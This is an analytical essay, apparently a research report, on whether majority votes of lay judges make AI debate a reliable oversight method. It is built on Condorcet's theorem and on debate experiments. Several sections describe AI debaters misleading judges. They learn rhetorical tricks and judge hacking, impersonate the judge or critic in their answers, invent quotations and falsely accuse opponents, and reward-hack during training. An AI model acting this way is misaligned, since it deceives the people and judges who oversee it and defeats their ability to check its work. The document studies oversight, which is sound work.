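Correlation does not determine the ceiling either. The table shows three mixtures of debates (figures are rounded). In each, a single judge is right 56 per cent of the time and the correlation between two judges is 0.08.

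| Mixture of debates | 11 judges right | 101 judges right | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% at 0.94, 88% at 0.51 | 58% | 63% | 100% |
| 70% at 0.65, 30% at 0.35 | 64% | 70% | 70% |
| 21% at 0.83, 79% at 0.49 | 58% | 54% | 21% |

The top and bottom rows differ mainly in whether judges do slightly better or slightly worse than chance on the hard debates. No experiment of ordinary size could distinguish 0.49 from 0.51, and the difference fully shows only in panels of thousands. The limits in those two rows therefore matter little for a panel of 11. But they show that average competence and correlation, which experimenters are most likely to report, are not enough to determine whether a much larger panel would be better. Experimenters need to know how competence is distributed across debates, especially how often it falls below one half.

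### When a small panel beats a large one

In the bottom row of the table, 101 judges are less reliable than 11 judges or a single judge. In a starker example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are difficult, with competence 0.49. A single person is right 74 per cent of the time, but a very large group is right only about half the time, because it is almost always wrong on the difficult problems. The tendency to competence condition fails here, since competence is often 0.49 and never 0.51.

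Biologists have found the same pattern in models of animal groups. In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, Kao and Couzin (2014) questioned the usual assumption that individuals make independent estimates from a single cue. In nature, neighbours often see or smell much the same thing, so their information is correlated. According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's summary of the work, *Collective Decision-Making*, larger groups did better in only a minority of the environments they considered. More often, a limited group, frequently a small one, was the most accurate.

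*The wisdom of stalemates*, a later study, describes a two-cue model with the same structure as the model in which the debate acts as an opinion leader. With probability *q*, an individual votes by an independently sampled cue, which is right with probability $r_I$, and otherwise by a cue that everyone shares, which is right with probability $r_C$. For a panel, the shared cue is the debate and the independent cue is what each judge already knows. If *q* is below 1/(2$r_I$), accuracy under majority voting peaks at a finite group size.

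Suppose that judges rely on their own knowledge half the time and otherwise follow the debate. Their own knowledge is right 80 per cent of the time, and the debate favours the correct answer 70 per cent of the time. Competence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9 when the debate favours the correct answer, and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 when it does not. The accuracy of large panels again approaches 70 per cent, but now from above. One judge is right 75 per cent of the time, five judges 79 per cent, 11 judges 77 per cent and 101 judges 71 per cent.

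The difference comes from how strongly the two kinds of debate pull the judges. When each judge has a 0.9 chance of being right, a panel of five is right 99 per cent of the time, so adding judges barely helps. When each has a 0.4 chance, a panel of five is still right 32 per cent of the time by luck, and a larger panel is right less often. In the original example, misleading debates pulled judges away from the truth exactly as hard as the others pulled them towards it, so the more common kind always determined whether adding judges helped. The two-cue model cannot produce that symmetry, because the judges' own knowledge helps them in both kinds of debate and weakens the pull of the misleading ones. Tendency to competence therefore fails whenever the debate is strong enough to mislead a large panel.

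Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2018) likewise concluded that a small group can beat a large one when the group faces a mix of easy and misleading tasks. These findings don't refute Condorcet's theorem. *Majority rules*, a review of research on how people use majority opinion, attributes Kao and Couzin's reversal to dependence between individuals' information, which the theorem assumes is absent.

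How much the reversal matters for AI debate depends on whether the debate is a better guide than the judges' own knowledge. In the two-cue model, when *q* is below the threshold, a very large panel is right with probability $r_C$, while one judge is right with probability $q\,r_I + (1-q)\,r_C$. The large panel is therefore more accurate than one judge if $r_C$ is greater than $r_I$, and less accurate if it is smaller. Developers intend AI debate for questions on which judges know little, so the debate should be the better guide. If the debate favours the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, judges relying on their own knowledge are right 55 per cent of the time, and each judge follows the debate with probability 0.6, accuracy peaks at 21 judges. The peak is less than a tenth of a percentage point above the 80 per cent limit, so a larger panel would waste money but not noticeably reduce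 accuracy.

An unreliable debate is more dangerous on subjects that citizens understand reasonably well, because it can replace many separate and fairly good opinions with one bad one. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* finds that dividing an animal group into modules reduces its effective size, which can improve accuracy when a shared cue would otherwise dominate the vote. Dividing a panel into small juries might help in the same way, but only where a small panel would be more accurate than a large one.

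## Are lay judges of AI debates right more often than chance?

The worked examples assumed how competent their panels were. In experiments on factual questions, people who had read a debate were right between 54 and 88 per cent of the time. The lowest figures are hard to distinguish from chance. The highest comes from debates in which the AI systems could quote a text that the judge had not read.

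### What counts as better than chance

With two options, a judge who guesses is right half the time, so the theorem requires judges to be right more than half the time. With more options, the requirement is weaker. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. They assume that judges vote independently, with the same probabilities, and that each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the most likely winner, and by the law of large numbers its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows.

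The table gives some of their results for three options. The first probability in each row belongs to the correct one.

| Probability of each vote | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.358 | 0.489 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.692 | 0.965 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.987 | almost 1 |

In the top row, 11 voters do worse than one because a tie for first place counts as a failure. In the middle row, where each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, it takes about a thousand voters to make a reliable group.

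With three options, a random guess is right one time in three. Judges who beat that rate are enough for a large panel to choose correctly only if the wrong votes spread evenly. Suppose that each judge has a 0.40 chance of choosing the correct answer, a 0.45 chance of choosing one popular mistake and a 0.15 chance of choosing the remaining option. Every judge does better than a random guess, but a large panel almost always picks the mistake.

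An AI debate usually sets two answers against each other, so the threshold is again one half. The judges' competence also depends on which wrong answer the other debater defends. If the judges in the middle row keep the same relative preferences when one option drops out, each is right 0.40/0.75, or 53 per cent, of the time against the stronger wrong answer, and a panel of 101 is right about 75 per cent of the time. Against the weaker one, each judge is right 62 per cent of the time and the panel 99 per cent.

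Even with two options, chance depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Suppose that a question has four equally likely answers, A, B, C and D, and that an organiser asks the judges only whether the answer is A. A judge who knows nothing picks one of the four at random and votes "A" only if that was the pick. This judge is right with probability

$$\tfrac14\times\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\times\tfrac34 = 0.625$$

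A judge with no knowledge is therefore above Condorcet's threshold. But when the answer is A, each such judge is right only a quarter of the time, so a large panel is almost always wrong. Over many questions the panel is right 75 per cent of the time, the same as always answering "not A".

In 2008 the philosopher David Estlund raised a difficulty of this kind, called the disjunction problem because "not A" is a disjunction, meaning several answers joined by "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which a panel must judge whether global temperature will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. If it will, most panellists are likely to wrongly answer no, because the evidence also fits many nearby figures. Average competence can still be above one half, but only because such specific claims are rarely true.

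Debate organisers can avoid much of the problem by having debaters argue for two equally specific answers. The risk is greater when they ask whether a single detailed claim is true or false.

### Judges of unequal ability

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all judges are equally competent, but real judges differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these differences are the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable. Suppose one judge is right 80 per cent of the time, and two others join, each right 55 per cent of the time. If they vote independently, their majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

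Theorists have partly extended the theorem to voters of unequal competence. If the group's average competence stays above one half, a very large group is almost certainly right. But adding a member may not make the group more reliable, since the new member may be much less competent than the existing ones.

Selection by lot removes this obstacle because a larger panel is a new random draw from the population, so its members are no weaker on average than those of a smaller panel. Suppose that a fifth of the population is right 80 per cent of the time on some kind of debate and everyone else is right 55 per cent of the time. Each seat then has a 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.60 chance of a correct vote. If competence is the same in every debate of that kind, Condorcet's formula applies with *p* = 0.60, so a panel of three is right 65 per cent of the time and a panel of 101 is right 98 per cent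 of the time. One person from the abler fifth would be right more often than the panel of three, though less often than the panel of 101. Such people may be hard to identify, because any indicator of competence, such as a university degree, can be wrong.

The average matters here, and it can differ from the competence of a typical member:

- If 30 per cent of people are right 95 per cent of the time and the rest only 40 per cent, the average is 0.565. A panel of 101 is right about nine times in ten, even though most of its members do worse than a coin.
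- If 70 per cent of people are right 55 per cent of the time and the rest only 20 per cent, the average is 0.445. Most members do better than a coin, yet a panel of 101 is right only 13 per cent of the time.

A badly misinformed minority can therefore lead a panel to the wrong verdict even when its other members are slightly more likely than chance to be right. Choosing judges by lot also leaves their votes correlated, because they all read the same debate.

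### Debates about a text the judge has not read

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran two of them, using hard reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. According to the titles of the two papers, neither one turn nor two turns of debate helped. Carro and colleagues summarize that short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate.

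Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see, and judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges had not read the science-fiction stories in dispute. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan and colleagues' non-expert human judges were right up to 88 per cent of the time.

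A competence of 0.88 would far exceed the 0.5 threshold in Condorcet's theorem, but the hidden text makes the task unusually favourable to debate. The judge starts with almost no relevant knowledge, and the text settles the question, so an honest debater can quote passages that a dishonest one then has to explain away. Accuracy in these experiments therefore mainly measures how well a debate conveys the contents of a document.

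Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. When the debaters had no privileged information, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. Kenton and colleagues also argued that a highly capable AI system would probably surpass people in several ways at once, including reasoning and creativity, and that giving debaters a hidden text reproduces only one kind of advantage.

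A lay panel could judge a debate about a company's confidential records, where the debaters may hold documents that the judges have never seen. It could also judge a debate about a public question, where the relevant facts are available to everyone and many judges have already formed an opinion.

### Debates on public questions

Rahman and colleagues studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They surveyed 650 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and selected 68 as judges. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims that fact-checkers had already compared with the scientific literature, such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

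Two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim for three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question either of them. The experimenters gave the debaters reference sources to cite, so the experiment falls somewhere between those with a hidden text and those with no text. Each judge answered before and after the debate and took part in several sessions.

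Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but fell slightly after a consultancy, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The consultant argued for the wrong answer in about half the sessions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have been right about half the time. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49 per cent kept that answer. Among judges with mainstream views, 9 per cent of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 23 per cent of consultancies.

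The judges' general outlook hardly affected their accuracy. After a debate, 71.1 per cent of the mainstream group's answers and 69.0 per cent of the sceptics' were right, a gain of about seven percentage points for each group. A lay panel could therefore include both kinds of citizen with little effect on its average competence on claims like these. However, both groups were already well above one half before the debate, so the experiment does not show that debate can lift judges over that threshold.

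Carro and colleagues tested a harder case. Their debaters, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received no sources and relied on what the model had learned in training. The experimenters wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned Frontier, a supercomputer launched in 2022. The true statement called it the first public computer to perform a billion billion calculations per second, and the false one gave it a much lower speed. The false statements were about as long and as detailed as the true ones, which guards against the disjunction problem.

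Each debater took three turns of up to 100 words. Some participants each chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. Others questioned a single consultant instead of reading a debate. In two further conditions, participants read a debate and voted before a group discussion, so these votes were still individual judgments.

| Condition | Judgments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
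| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

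The main result is a statistically significant rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. About a fifth of these judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4 per cent switched the other way. Consultancy raised judges' confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale but did not make them more accurate.

This is good evidence that debate improved people's answers, but weaker evidence that their answers were then better than chance. After the debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 48 to 68 per cent, which includes 50 per cent. Combining the three groups who read a debate gives stronger evidence. Of these 324 people, 48.5 per cent were right before the debate and 58.6 per cent (190 people) were right afterwards, with an interval of about 53 to 64 per cent. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the headline gain of sixteen,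 partly because the 92 judges in the main condition happened to start lower than the others.

The starting figure of 41 per cent reflects how Carro and colleagues balanced the judges' beliefs and wrote the statements, so none of these percentages estimates the competence of the general public. They first asked participants for a general belief about the topic, such as whether scientists had built computers of Frontier's speed. They wanted about half the judges to hold the wrong belief. The two groups were already fairly even, and where they were not, they randomly discarded responses from the larger one. They had also written the statements so that the wrong general belief pointed towards the false specific statement.

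The results for each belief group are more useful for thinking about a population with a different mix. In the main condition, judges with the right general belief went from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent, and judges with the wrong one from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent. If a share *g* of the population holds the right belief, the accuracy to expect after a debate is

$$0.702\,g + 0.444\,(1-g)$$

Lay judges would be right more than half the time if more than about 22 per cent of them had the right general belief. If 90 per cent did, they would be right 68 per cent of the time. These estimates are rough because each rate behind them comes from fewer than 50 people.

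The answer key may also contain errors, since no specialist checked the statements. For example, one statement marked true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which an informed reader could dispute. If some of the key's answers are wrong, and judges' mistakes are unrelated to those errors, the measured accuracy is closer to 50 per cent than the real accuracy is. If one answer in ten were wrong, a measured 57.6 per cent would mean a real accuracy of about 59.5 per cent.

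Confident judgments were more often correct. In a pool of individual judgments made after a debate, 61.3 per cent were correct. The figure was 74 per cent among judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and 75 per cent among those with a confidence of at least 85, which made up little more than a quarter of the pool. Even these judges were overconfident. Rahman and colleagues also found the most overconfidence among judges who rated their confidence above 80. Counting only confident votes might produce a more competent panel, but it might also simply select the easier debates.

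### Average competence and hard cases

A lay panel would judge different questions from the ones experimenters choose. If an AI model judges most debates, developers would probably send the panel those that seem doubtful. Suppose that 60 per cent of debates are easy, with competence 0.8, and 40 per cent are hard, with competence 0.4. Average competence is then 0.64. If developers refer every hard debate to the panel but only one easy debate in five, 77 per cent of the panel's debates are hard and average competence falls to 0.49, even though the judges are just as able.

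According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may be wrong more often than not in trials where a lying witness seems honest. In an AI debate with assigned positions, one debater always defends a false answer, like the lying witness, and the panel's competence depends on how often that debater seems honest. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment defended fixed statements, so the results are weak evidence about debaters who can look for the falsehoods people find most believable.

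Across the three groups who read a debate, 143 judges began with a wrong general belief, and they are the closest these experiments come to a hard case. Their accuracy rose from 28 to 44 per cent, which is a considerable improvement for an individual but does little for a majority vote. A panel of 101 judges who each had a 0.44 chance of being right would reach the correct verdict only about 11 per cent of the time. The 44 per cent figure is uncertain, with an interval from about 36 to 52 per cent. But if a misconception is so common that nearly everyone on a panel shares it, debate may have to persuade many more people than it did here before a large panel becomes useful.

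Finding out which debates mislead judges would take far more data than these experiments collected. Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debate sessions on 121 claims, an average of fewer than four judgments per claim. If a typical judge has a 0.6 chance of being right about a claim, at most one of four judges will be right 18 per cent of the time, so a poor score from four judges is weak evidence that the debate was misleading. Distinguishing a competence of 0.6 from one of 0.4 with 95 per cent reliability takes about 65 judges per debate, or about 6,500 judgments for 100 debates.

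Outside an experiment, nobody knows the correct answers, and the vote alone cannot show whether judges are right more often than chance. Goodin considers a large electorate that splits 60 to 40 between two propositions. By Condorcet's reasoning, the voters' average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40, but the result does not show which. The same is true of a large panel that splits 60 to 40 on an AI debate. If misleading debates, where competence is 0.40, are as common among the cases referred to panels as debates that help judges find the truth, where competence is 0.60, the majority's verdict is no more likely to be right than wrong.

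## Can debaters mislead a whole panel at once?

An AI debater can change the share of misleading debates, which was fixed in the examples so far. It is rewarded for winning, and when it has to defend a false answer, it can win only by misleading most of the judges.

### From chance to an opponent

In the 70/30 example, where three debates in ten mislead the judges, a very large panel is right 70 per cent of the time. That calculation treats misleading transcripts as a matter of chance and leaves out any deliberate effort by debaters to mislead the panel.

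Suppose instead that a dishonest debater can choose among *k* lines of argument on each question. Each line has an independent 30 per cent chance of misleading the judges, and the debater has learned to tell which ones will. If the honest debater has no effective reply, a debate stays truth-conducive only when every line fails, which happens with probability $0.7^k$.

| Lines to choose from | One judge right | Very large panel right |
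|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 70% |
| 3 | 45% | 34% |
| 10 | 36% | 3% |

A single judge has a 35 per cent chance of being right in a misleading debate and at least that chance in any other, but a very large panel's chance can fall below 35 per cent.

Measurements made before training cannot rule out that debaters could mislead a whole panel at once. Misleading debates may be rare before AI systems are trained to debate and common after the same systems have been rewarded thousands of times for winning. Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about the average case, not about the worst claims a debater could find by searching. They also cite a 2024 Anthropic study by Durmus and colleagues, which found that larger and more capable Claude models were more persuasive. The people on a lay panel do not improve at the same rate as the models.

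A debater can mislead a panel without fooling nearly every judge. Suppose judges vote independently and are each right 56 per cent of the time in every debate. If a rhetorical trick makes each of them 8.6 percentage points more likely to vote for the false answer, their competence falls to 47.4 per cent, which is below half.

| Judges | Panel right without the trick | Panel right with the trick |
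|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 47% |
| 3 | 59% | 46% |
| 11 | 66% | 43% |
| 101 | 89% | 30% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 5% |

The trick lowers one judge's accuracy by 9 percentage points and the accuracy of a 101-judge panel by 59. Majority voting amplifies small leanings in either direction, so when each judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large panel is almost certain to reach the wrong verdict.

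Majority rule also gives the debater more reason to learn the trick. For a debater with the false answer, the trick raises the chance of winning from 44 to 53 per cent with one judge, and from 11 to 70 per cent with a panel of 101. If the reward depends on the majority verdict, the debater is likely to learn the trick faster in training with a large panel. If the reward is the share of votes, the trick raises the reward by 8.6 points whatever the size of the panel, although the gain can still be measured more precisely with a larger panel.

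### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

The push of 8.6 points comes from a Brown University experiment reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In it, 369 people judged debates about short detective stories they had not read. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. Both debaters knew the whole story and were told not to invent evidence. Each spoke three times, to describe the case, make an accusation and rebut the other side. Each participant judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

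The experimenters generated one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one debater's accusation and rebuttal to include one of four tricks:

- **Anchoring.** The debater rearranges its material to exploit people's tendency to hold on to whatever they hear first.
- **Verbosity.** The debater speaks at greater length and adds another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies.** The debater uses flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options or a distorted version of the opponent's argument.
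- **Jargon.** The debater uses technical or legal language that adds no substance.

Each trick was assigned to the culprit's accuser as often as to the innocent suspect's, which separates the effect of the trick from the effect of being right. There were two versions of every combination, making 64 manipulated debates and 68 debates in all.

Liu and colleagues measured the shift as half the difference between how often judges chose a side when it used a trick and how often they chose it when its opponent did. They estimated the shift at 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This range matters far more for a panel than for one judge. If the true shift is 2.9 points, competence in the example falls from 0.56 to 0.531, and a panel of 101 is still right 73 per cent of the time. If it is 14.2 points, competence falls to 0.418 and the panel is right about 5 per cent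 of the time.

The experiment supports a general effect but does not show which tricks work. The estimated effects of the four tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant on its own, because only a fraction of the participants saw each trick.

The way the debates were chosen also affects the result. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the side using the trick and moved none away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on an AI judge, and the average effect of jargon or long-windedness may be smaller. The screening is less of a problem for predicting what a trained debater might do, since training also keeps the tricks that work. A debater trained on people's verdicts would select its tricks by their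 effect on people instead of AI models, and might find stronger ones.

A larger effect appeared by accident, with judges right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but the order never changed within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first group may have been easier.

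Other evidence points the opposite way. *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by Carro and colleagues, found that judges could favour the second speaker, so in their later study they had the debaters write simultaneously. An order effect in either direction would push the whole panel the same way, unless the organisers varied the order between judges. If order fully explained the gap in the detective stories, a panel of 101 would almost always be right when the truthful debater spoke first, but only about 3 per cent of the time when that debater spoke second.

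### Judge hacking and mixed juries

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use. In judge hacking, a debater learns which tricks work by being rewarded for winning. This requires judges to make a predictable error and the debater to have a way of steering the debate towards it. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata warn that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. In recursive debates, the debaters keep breaking a dispute into smaller ones, as in the example of counting prime numbers. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk, and predict that a majority vote will preserve any bias that most of the jury shares.

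Diversity helps when different people fall for different tricks, because the debater has to address all the judges with one transcript. Suppose that the population consists of three equal groups whose members are right 65 per cent of the time. For each group there is a trick that lowers its members' competence to 0.30 and leaves the others unaffected. If all 101 judges come from one group, the debater uses the trick for that group and the panel is almost never right. If organisers draw the judges by lot from the whole population, any one trick lowers the average competence only to

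$$\tfrac13(0.65 + 0.65 + 0.30) \approx 0.53$$

and the panel is still right about 75 per cent of the time.

If another trick lowered every judge's competence from 0.65 to 0.48, each affected judge would lose 17 percentage points instead of 35, but the mixed panel's accuracy would fall to about 34 per cent. A debater facing mixed panels would therefore gain more from a weak trick that works on every judge than from a strong one that works on a third of them.

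Errors shared by AI judges can persist when they judge as a panel. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models could tell whether answers were correct, and formed every possible jury of three from the five best. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a false general belief about the topic of a debate. In panels of three, these judges were right 10.9 per cent of the time before reading the debate and 3.9 per cent afterwards. The debaters did not know what the judges believed, so this was not judge hacking, and the dishonest debater had little need to mislead judges who were already mostly wrong. In the same study, people with false beliefs judged more accurately after a debate, so the results for humans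 are less discouraging.

If a debater can mislead a whole panel, a unanimous vote may be a bad sign. In the standard theory, every extra vote for one side makes that side more likely to be right. According to *when consensus acquits*, this result depends on the assumption that the judges' information is conditionally independent, and it changes wherever someone could capture the whole court. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, where a unanimous vote to convict set the defendant free.

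The same reversal can occur in a panel of 11. Suppose that in nine debates out of ten, the judges vote independently and each is right 65 per cent of the time. In the tenth, the dishonest debater uses a trick that gives each judge a 95 per cent chance of voting for the false answer. The chance that the verdict is correct then depends on the vote as follows.

| Vote | Verdict correct |
|---|---|
| 6–5 | 65% |
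| 7–4 | 86% |
| 8–3 | 95% |
| 9–2 | 92% |
| 10–1 | 58% |
| 11–0 | 12% |

Independent judges with a competence of 0.65 are unanimously right in fewer than one in a hundred debates, so most unanimous votes come from the debates with the trick. Unanimous verdicts are less reliable than divided ones only when the trick is very strong. With an effect as weak as the one Liu and colleagues measured, a unanimous verdict would still be more reliable.

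### Can the other debater undo the trick?

All these examples leave out the honest debater, who can point out that an argument is padded or that a technical term means nothing. Every judge will read the reply, so an effective one is also a common cause, and majority rule amplifies its effect as strongly as it amplifies the trick's. If the reply restores each judge's competence from 0.474 to 0.56, the probability that a panel of 101 is right rises from 30 to 89 per cent.

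The detective-story experiment could not test this. Liu and colleagues rewrote one debater's speeches but kept the opponent's speeches from the ordinary debate. The opponent was therefore answering an argument that the judges never saw, and had no chance to expose the trick.

Their questionnaire offers indirect evidence. After voting, 30 per cent of the judges who had read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side with the trick. These judges had voted for that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the rest. If a reply made every judge as alert as that 30 per cent, the trick might stop working. But the vote may instead explain the suspicion, because people who had already voted against a side may have been readier to call it biased.

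A reply helps only if the honest debater finds the flaw and the judges believe it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined the errors AI judges make when a critic disputes a proposed answer. In most of their comparisons, at least 70 per cent of the errors were acceptances of a wrong answer, which suggests that critics miss real flaws. Critics seldom invented flaws, at rates of 0.8 to 1.7 per cent on the ARC reasoning tasks and 3.0 to 10.7 per cent on programming problems. These critics had not been trained with rewards for winning.

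The most direct evidence on what such training does comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind. One copy of a model solved competition-style maths problems, and another copy criticised the solutions. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged whether each final answer was right, giving eight verdicts per solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers did not give the judge or the debaters the correct answers, but used them to check what training had done.

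Without a critic, the solver hacked the judge, and its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. About 30 per cent of the way through training, roughly nine solutions in ten contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic. Asking the same judge eight times did not help, because the solver was exploiting the judge's systematic errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a related failure when models train on their own verdicts without an answer key.

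With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers. It did not collapse afterwards. An opponent can therefore protect a judge from a debater that is learning to exploit it.

The critic then learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers had to cap it at 150 words or fewer, and they think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. Even with the cap, they write in their post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution. They attribute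 part of its advantage to speaking second, because it could adapt its attack to the solution while the solver had to prepare for any attack. Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment with different models, also saw the solver become more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

The benefit of letting the solver reply was clearest with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts were more accurate, and the solver was nearly as accurate as it was with the stronger judge. But the solver also learned to use capitals and accuse the critic in its replies.

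Another experiment suggests why exposing a trick may be difficult. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when the researchers trained it on that task, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent to give the critic a useful signal.

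It is uncertain how far this applies to citizens. People do not favour the same things as a small language model, and few would believe a debater that pretended to be the judge. But the DeepMind team suspects that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of rewards, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something counteracts this. Although a lay panel has new members for every debate, the habits they share with the rest of the population stay fixed, so debaters could learn to exploit them.

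### When tricks cancel out

Honest debaters can use tricks too. If both debaters pad their speeches, and padding helps each of them equally, the effects may cancel out. The statistical model that Liu and colleagues used implies this, because it assumes a trick shifts judges by the same amount toward whichever debater uses it. They never tested a debate with tricks on both sides.

The effects of the trick have to cancel within each debate, not just on average across debates, to leave the panel's accuracy unchanged. Suppose that only one debater in each debate uses the 8.6-point trick, and that half the time it is the honest one. Each judge's competence is then 0.646 in half of the debates and 0.474 in the other half, which still averages 56 per cent. A panel of 101 is almost always right in the first half and right 30 per cent of the time in the second. Overall it is right about 65 per cent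 of the time, compared with 89 per cent if nobody used the trick. An experiment that measured only individual accuracy would not detect this loss.

Debaters with equal access to a trick also may not benefit from it equally. Carro and colleagues (2025) reported that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. On factual questions whose answers the debaters know, this should favour the truth. But the study used subjective questions, where the same advantage would push the panel towards the AI model's own opinion, and judges would have no answer key to reveal it. Discussing their maths results, Kenton and colleagues similarly expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones when there is no objective basis for the verdict.

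## Do panels judge AI debates better than single people?

The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Carro and colleagues. After a debate, the majority vote of three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for single people. Condorcet's theorem predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is far too small to distinguish from chance. Letting people discuss the debate had no measurable effect.

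### Majority votes of three people

Carro and colleagues formed their panels afterwards, from answers that 324 people had given individually in the three conditions where participants read a debate and then answered a question about it. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, which produced 72 panels with 216 members. A real panel with a secret ballot would produce much the same data, since its members would also read and vote alone. But people who know that others are voting too may try less hard.

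| | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Majority vote, 36 panels where most members began with the right general belief | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Majority vote, 36 panels where most began with the wrong one | 19.4% | 41.7% |
| Confidence-weighted vote, all 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| All 324 people, individually | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The rise from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent is statistically significant, and Carro and colleagues conclude that voting yields the largest gains of their multi-judge procedures. However, the rise compares panels before a debate with panels after it, so it mainly measures the effect of the debate. Voting makes this effect look larger. If three independent judges each have competence *p*, their majority is right with probability

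$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Near *p* = 0.5, this expression changes 1.5 times as fast as *p* does. Among the 216 panel members, 43 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 15 switched the other way, a net gain of 13.0 points. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives 19.4 points, exactly the panels' gain. Part of that gain comes from a low starting point, because majority voting makes a panel less accurate than its members when fewer than half of them are right.

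Measuring what voting itself added requires comparing panels with individuals after the debate. Carro and colleagues do not report how often the 216 panel members were right individually, but two reasonable estimates are 58.6 per cent, the figure for all 324 people, and 61.3 per cent, the accuracy they give for a pool of individual judgments made after a debate.

| Individual accuracy | Independent panel of three | Observed panels | Gain from voting |
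|---|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | 62.8% | 62.5% | 3.9 points (4.2 predicted) |
| 61.3% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 1.2 points (5.4 predicted) |

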